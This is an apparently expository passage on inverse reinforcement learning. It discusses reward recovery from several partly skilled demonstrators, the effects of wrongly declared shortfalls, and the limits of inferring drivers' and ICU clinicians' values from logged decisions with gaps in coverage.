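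A similar reward shows that coverage alone can't make the recovery gap small. It spreads most of its value evenly over all pairs, which affects every policy equally, and puts the rest on the pair that $\pi^*$ avoids. The amount on that pair can be chosen so that $\pi^*$ falls short by exactly the smallest declared shortfall, $\min_k \varepsilon_k$, provided some policy can visit the pair at least that often. No policy falls short by more than $\pi^*$ does, so the reward satisfies every demonstrator's constraint. The recovery gap is therefore at least $\min_k \varepsilon_k$, however many demonstrators there are and whatever they cover. Exact recovery requires at least one demonstrator with a declared shortfall of zero.

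Coverage is still necessary. A reward that has the same positive value on all visited state-action pairs and is zero elsewhere is always feasible. If $\pi^*$ sometimes visits pairs that no demonstrator visited, it is suboptimal under this reward, even if one demonstrator's declared shortfall is zero.

### Experiments with partly skilled demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to a goal. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and otherwise took the best route without them. The learner received 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and every declared shortfall was 0.1. The table shows how far the optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

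| Who knows what | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator $k$ knows the first $k$ portals | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Demonstrator $k$ knows the first $k$ portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first setting, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. The result in the second setting is more striking because no demonstrator knows more than one portal, yet the learned reward leads to near-optimal use of all twenty portals.

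These scores are for one selected reward, not for the worst reward in the set. With every declared shortfall at 0.1, the intersection still contains rewards under which the optimal policy is 0.1 short, so the selection rule must account for part of the 0.043 score. The rule picks the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. The maximum-entropy method doesn't use this information about the baseline.

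A second experiment fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and wrote a placeholder in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. With the new method, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, worse than chance. For any given tool, four of the five demonstrators wrote the placeholder, so a method that fits frequencies learns to favour it. The baseline in the new method's selection rule consisted entirely of placeholders, which gave the method direct evidence that they were bad.

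The neural version used for the language model is fully offline and enforces the primal conditions only on recorded data, so, like the 2024 method, it does not check untried actions. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a margin that makes unvisited state-action pairs look worse. This discourages a planner from trying them, but it assumes without evidence from the data that they are bad.

### When the declared shortfall is wrong

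The consistency assumption requires someone to declare each demonstrator's shortfall. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 0.5. One demonstrator always takes action 1 and has a declared shortfall of 0. Another always takes action 2, so their true shortfall is 0.5. The table shows what the learner concludes from different declared values for the second demonstrator.

| Declared shortfall | $g$ allowed | True value of 0.5 included? |
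|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | no |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | yes, but the second person adds nothing |

If the declared value is too small, the feasible set excludes the true reward, and more data from the same demonstrators will not correct the error. The result also gives no sign of the error, because the intersection is never empty, however false the declarations are. It always contains the constant rewards, which make every shortfall zero.

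The damage depends on whether the declared value is zero. With 0.2, the set still contains a flattened copy of the true reward, which ranks the two actions correctly but understates the difference. A planner that had to give up 0.3 in reward for access to action 1 would decline, although the action is worth 0.5. With a declared value of 0, the preference between the actions is lost entirely. Falsely declaring a demonstrator optimal is therefore worse than underestimating a shortfall that is known to be positive.

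Safe overestimates of the shortfall can easily be too large to help. Poiani and colleagues derive limits on the shortfall that hold for any reward, but several are weak at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible shortfall is 10. If the weaker expert is optimal for a discount factor of 0.8, the limit is 10. If the expert is optimal for different transitions, the limit reaches 10 once the next-state probabilities for some state-action pair differ by a total of 0.056. The limit is more useful if the expert departs from the optimal policy in at most 10% of decisions in any state, in which case it is 2.

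A minimum shortfall can also be informative. Knowing that a demonstrator is at least 0.2 short excludes the zero reward and every other reward that makes all policies equally good. Poiani and colleagues point out that very poor demonstrators narrow the feasible set most when a minimum shortfall is known. They also show that declaring an exact shortfall can leave no feasible reward, for example if two people behave identically but one is declared to be worse. This contradiction reveals that a declaration is wrong.

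If the shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with large values and lowering them gradually while watching validation performance and constraint violations. Violations are a poor guide because a constant reward satisfies every constraint, whatever the shortfalls are set to. A learner with only the demonstrations cannot measure validation performance, because that requires independent evidence of what is good, such as people's comparisons between runs.

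## Inferring values from records of human decisions

The ten highway drivers sat at a 3D display connected to a traffic simulator. A built-in controller set the car's speed and kept a safe distance, so the drivers decided only when to change lanes. A lane change took three seconds, and the drivers could not cancel it once it had begun. The log contains about five and a half hours of driving, most of it spent staying in the same lane.

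Lazzati and colleagues wrote three kinds of reward by hand and had PIRLO classify each one for every driver.

| Reward | Certified | Undecided | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: positive for whatever that driver did | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible: penalties for a right lane that isn't free, a car ahead, and changing lanes | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Reversed: the plausible reward with its signs switched | 0 | 0 | 10 |

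The only reward PIRLO certified restates the driver's behaviour. The plausible reward had little chance of being certified with so few runs. Suppose all 80 states occur at some step and $\delta=0.05$. Even a manoeuvre that appeared in all 500 pooled runs at one step would then have a margin for error of about 1.0, which allows PIRLO to move half the probability to other next states. With hundreds of steps left, that uncertainty can outweigh almost any immediate advantage of the driver's choice. We can therefore learn little about those six drivers from their undecided verdicts.

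The exclusions look stronger because a reward has to fail under every model within these wide margins, but they may depend on very little behaviour. Nothing follows the last step of a run, so the driver's action there must have the highest immediate reward. If the reversed reward favours the lane change itself, a single run in which the driver does not change lanes at the last step is enough to exclude it. Likewise, one lane change at the last step would exclude the plausible reward. Lazzati and colleagues do not report which steps led to the exclusions.

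The researchers who collected the recordings had already grouped the drivers by apparent motive. In their grouping, the four drivers for whom PIRLO excluded the plausible reward all tend to keep right, and three of them return to the right lane after overtaking. Five of the six drivers whose cases PIRLO left undecided rarely use the right lane.

The wording of the reward may explain this. Lazzati and colleagues describe a penalty when the right lane is *not* free, whereas the original researchers penalised drivers for leaving a free right lane unused. If the description is accurate, and a car already in the rightmost lane counts as having no free lane to its right, the test penalised these four drivers for keeping right. This explanation does not fit the sixth undecided driver, who moves right at every opportunity. Lazzati and colleagues caution that their reward differs from the original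 and that their states are coarser.

### Two readings of the same hospital

Hospital records can take the same form as the driving log, with measurements as states and treatments as actions. MIMIC-IV, a public database, contains intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) used these records to infer what clinicians were trying to achieve for 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

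The researchers sorted the patients' measurements into 200 states per condition. For low blood pressure, the possible actions were no treatment, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), a bolus of epinephrine, or both. They then used maximum-entropy IRL to assign each state a reward between −1 and 1. They scored each patient's treatment by how much less reward it earned than the best available actions, dropped the worst-scoring half of the patients, and fitted the reward again.

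For low blood pressure, the 25 states with the highest final reward have an average lactate level of 2.0, compared with 5.3 in the 25 lowest. High lactate is a sign that tissues lack oxygen. Liver enzymes are also far worse in the low-reward states. Both differences fit the idea that clinicians want to prevent organ damage. But average blood pressure is lower in the high-reward states (69) than in the low-reward ones (76), although the low-reward states vary widely. For sepsis, patients in all of the highest-reward states are breathing pure oxygen, compared with 21% oxygen in ordinary air. Patients who need pure oxygen are usually very ill, so this reward is hard to interpret as a description of what clinicians hope for.

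The checks were mostly internal. Bovenzi and colleagues got similar results when they kept 20%, 50% or 80% of the patients. Patients whose treatment scored badly also tended to end up in states with lower reward, but the same learned reward determined both the scores and the value of the final states. Hospital deaths are a more independent check, and the death rate among dropped patients did not differ significantly from the rate among the rest (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is only one outcome and that some patients were sicker than others to begin with.

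The scoring rule also counts only the expected reward of the next state, so a clinician who lets a patient get worse over the next hour for the sake of improvement over the next day appears to have made a mistake. It also requires the transition probabilities for every treatment in every state, including treatments that no patient in that state received.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) also try to explain why clinicians treat apparently similar patients differently, but they assume the opposite explanation. They trust the clinicians and suppose that the records omit something the clinicians knew, such as how a patient looked at the bedside. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both papers.

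The 2026 paper covers 1,684 intensive-care stays involving low blood pressure and about 100,000 hourly decisions to give no treatment, a vasopressor, a fluid bolus, or both. The method first fits one reward for all stays. It then holds that reward fixed and, for each stay, looks for the smallest adjustments that make the clinicians' actions look nearly optimal. The paper uses the average size of these adjustments to measure how much information may be missing.

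| Variables in the state | Actions matched by one reward | Matched after adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The rise to about 90% is weak evidence that hidden information exists. Each stay contains about 59 decisions and gets 120 adjustable numbers, so a close fit is unsurprising, even though the method pushes most of those numbers towards zero. The last column is more informative, because the required adjustment more than halves once the useful variables are included. Benac and colleagues also tested the measure in a simulated cancer clinic where they chose what to hide. The average adjustment rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as they hid more.

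Neither paper can establish from the records alone whether a clinician who departed from the usual treatment made a mistake or knew something more. Benac and colleagues say that choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more. The choice also matters for fairness. Bovenzi and colleagues found that following the consensus would raise the learned reward slightly more for Black than for White patients with low blood pressure, and they see this as a sign of unequal care. An unrecorded difference between the two groups could produce the same gap.

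### Why a treatment may be missing

Some treatments are absent from a dataset because the researchers left them off their list of actions. For sepsis, Bovenzi and colleagues list ventilation, glucocorticoids, antibiotics, vasoactive drugs and no treatment. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, study 9,306 sepsis cases from the same database and list only doses of fluids and vasopressors. Fluids are therefore an untried action in the first study and antibiotics in the second, whatever the patients received.

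Other treatments are on the list but rare in some states. Bovenzi and colleagues kept any state with at least ten readings. If clinicians give a treatment to one in ten patients in a state, ten independent readings from that state will contain no example of it 35% of the time.

Suppose a drug never appears in the records of some group of patients. Let a recovery be worth 1 and let $c$, between −1 and 1, be the drug's burden on the same scale. A trial elsewhere found that 50% of such patients recover without the drug and 80% with it. Not giving the drug is therefore worth 0.5, and giving it is worth $0.8-c$.

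| Why the drug never appears | What follows about its burden |
|---|---|
| Doctors considered the drug and rejected it | $c\ge 0.3$ |
| The drug was unavailable | nothing |
| Doctors gave the drug to everyone, but the records omit it | $c\le 0.3$ |

The same empty database column can therefore support opposite conclusions about what doctors value. IRL methods normally assume that the expert rejected every listed action they did not take.

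Even a genuine rejection must be interpreted carefully, because it reflects what the doctor believed about the drug. A doctor who thinks it helps only 60% of patients will reject it whenever $c$ is above 0.1. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which studies clinicians overriding a computer's recommendation, contrasts two clinicians who decline the same diabetes drug. One is a novice who doesn't know the drug well, and the other is an experienced doctor who has seen that the patient's potassium is too high. Only the second refusal is good evidence about the drug's drawbacks for that patient. In other cases the patient may have refused the drug, so the record reflects the patient's values instead of the doctor's.

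If the drug was unavailable, the learner should remove it from the list of actions for those patients. The doctors' choices then need to be optimal among fewer actions, so the feasible set and the sets that bracket it grow or stay the same. The highway table has a similar problem. None of its five features gives the car's lane, so the learner can't tell that a driver in the rightmost lane cannot move right, and it may wrongly treat staying in lane as a choice.

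Rules and guidelines are harder to classify. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests treating guidelines, toxicity limits and eligibility criteria in cancer care as constraints that all patients share, separate from individual preferences such as longer survival or a better quality of life. This is reasonable for a limit that nobody can break. But if a doctor could have departed from a guideline and chose not to, treating the guideline as a hard constraint discards evidence about how much the doctor values following it.

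Unrecorded treatment also distorts the apparent effects of other actions. In the last row of the table, 80% of the patients marked as untreated recover, because all of them received the drug. A learner without the trial results would conclude that patients do well without treatment. The mismatch with the trial's 50% suggests that the records may be incomplete.

### How coding hides gaps in coverage

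Leaving out a variable can make coverage look better while making the conclusions worse. Benac and colleagues describe doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. Suppose each treatment cures 90% of the patients who get it but would cure only 20% of the others.

| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
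|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure (25%) | 90% | no data (in truth 20%) |
| High blood pressure (75%) | no data (in truth 20%) | 90% |
| All, with blood pressure left out | 90% | 90% |

When the data include blood pressure, half of the state-treatment pairs have no observations, and the learner can detect that it lacks information about them. Without blood pressure, only one state remains, both treatments appear in it, and coverage is complete. The learner then estimates that either treatment would cure 90% of all patients, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

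The inferred values are also wrong. Suppose that doctors value a recovery at 1 and treatment A has a burden of 0.1. Giving A to patients with low blood pressure is right, since it has an expected value of 0.8 and B has 0.2. In the merged data, A has an expected value of 0.8 and B has 0.9, so the learner rejects the doctors' true reward. It would accept a reward of −1 for recovery and no burden for either treatment, because the two treatments seem to produce the same number of recoveries. If the data included blood pressure and the true cure rates were known, the learner would reject that reward.

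Merging actions has similar effects. Jeong and colleagues divide the non-zero doses of fluids and of vasopressors into four groups each and add a group for no dose, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. Each non-zero group contains about a quarter of the non-zero doses, however wide a range it covers. The top group has no upper limit, so a learner would use the effects of ordinary large doses to predict the effect of a dose larger than anyone ever gave. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* uses only three groups per drug, so that each of its nine combinations is well represented. That makes estimates more stable, but it adds no information about the rare doses.

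Filling in missing measurements can also create false coverage. Bovenzi and colleagues used a normal value for each vital sign until someone first measured it. A very ill patient whom doctors treated before taking measurements can therefore appear in the data as a healthy patient who received a strong drug. The learner then seems to have evidence of what the drug does to healthy patients.

Pooling records from several people can fill gaps in coverage, as it did for the drivers who never moved left, because the simulator follows the same rules whoever is driving. Pooling is riskier in a hospital, where doctors treat different patients. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) warns that records from several clinicians need not come from a single expert policy, and that groups of oncologists may differ because their patients do.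 If one doctor's patients do well on a drug that another doctor never uses, the second doctor's patients might still do badly on it.

### What such records can still support

An observed choice can rule out some motives even when the effects of the alternatives are unknown. In the drug example, suppose that doctors rejected the drug and nobody knows its effect, so anywhere from 0% to 100% of patients might recover with it. The refusal rules out a burden below −0.5, because the drug would then be so pleasant in itself that doctors should give it even if it cured nobody. A burden of at least 0.5 would explain the refusal whatever the drug's effect, because the drug would not be worth giving even if it cured everyone. Whether a burden between these values explains the refusal depends on the unknown recovery rate.

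Records are also useful for predicting familiar decisions, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. The single reward fitted by Benac and colleagues matched 63% of hourly treatment decisions when it used all recorded variables, compared with 55% from time alone. The researchers who recorded the highway drivers trained a small network to imitate each one. Each network generally predicted its own driver's manoeuvres well but could fail on other drivers with the same apparent motives, so predicting one person's decisions well doesn't guarantee explaining why that person acts.

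Domain knowledge can narrow the undecided range without new records. If doctors are confident that between 70% and 90% of patients would recover with the drug, the range of undecided burdens shrinks from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Knowledge about which actions were possible also helps. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses standard operating procedures to define which corrections a pilot may make from each of 27 flight states, and infers a reward from expert flights. The inferred reward no longer has to account for why pilots avoided moves that the procedures forbid. As with medical guidelines, this restriction is safe only if the pilots could not reasonably have made those moves.

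### The most useful extra data

The next table shows how additional information changes the conclusion about the drug's burden, assuming that the doctors had the drug available and rejected it.

| Information | Excluded | Undecided | Certain to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone | below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 and above |
| Doctors' estimate of 70–90% recovery | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 and above |
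| Trial showing 80% recovery | below 0.3 | none | 0.3 and above |
| Trial, plus the same doctors' choices for a second group | below 0.3 and above 0.4 | none | 0.3 to 0.4 |

In the last row, the doctors give the drug to a second group of patients, whose chance of recovery it raises from 50% to 90%. If the burden is the same for both groups, it can't exceed 0.4. The trial shows what the untried drug does, but we get both a lower and an upper bound on the burden only when the doctors' choices vary with how much the drug helps.

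Adding another million patients who never received the drug would not change this table. With outcomes for 100 comparable patients who did receive it, an 80% recovery rate could be estimated with a standard error of 4 percentage points. These patients could come from a trial or from doctors with different habits. The doctors' ordinary records are less reliable than a trial because they may not show why the doctors chose the drug.

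Analysts should often start by asking whether the drug was available and whether the records would show its use. The answer determines whether there is an inequality and which way it points, and no analysis of the existing records can replace it. Logs of declined recommendations provide part of the answer automatically, since they record that a clinician saw the option and turned it down.

People can also describe their values directly. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* notes that inferring rewards from clinicians' past actions requires sufficient coverage of their decisions, and compares this approach with others that elicit doctors' and patients' preferences about cost, effectiveness and side effects. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns treatment objectives from discharge summaries, which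 can contain reasons that a table of doses lacks, though their writers already know how the patient did.

Direct questions are most efficient when they are about what the records leave uncertain. If the burden is known to be between 0.3 and 0.4, a researcher can ask the doctors whether they would give the drug if it raised a patient's chance of recovery by 35 percentage points. Provided that the doctors would act as they say, the burden is at most 0.35 if they answer yes and at least 0.35 if they answer no.
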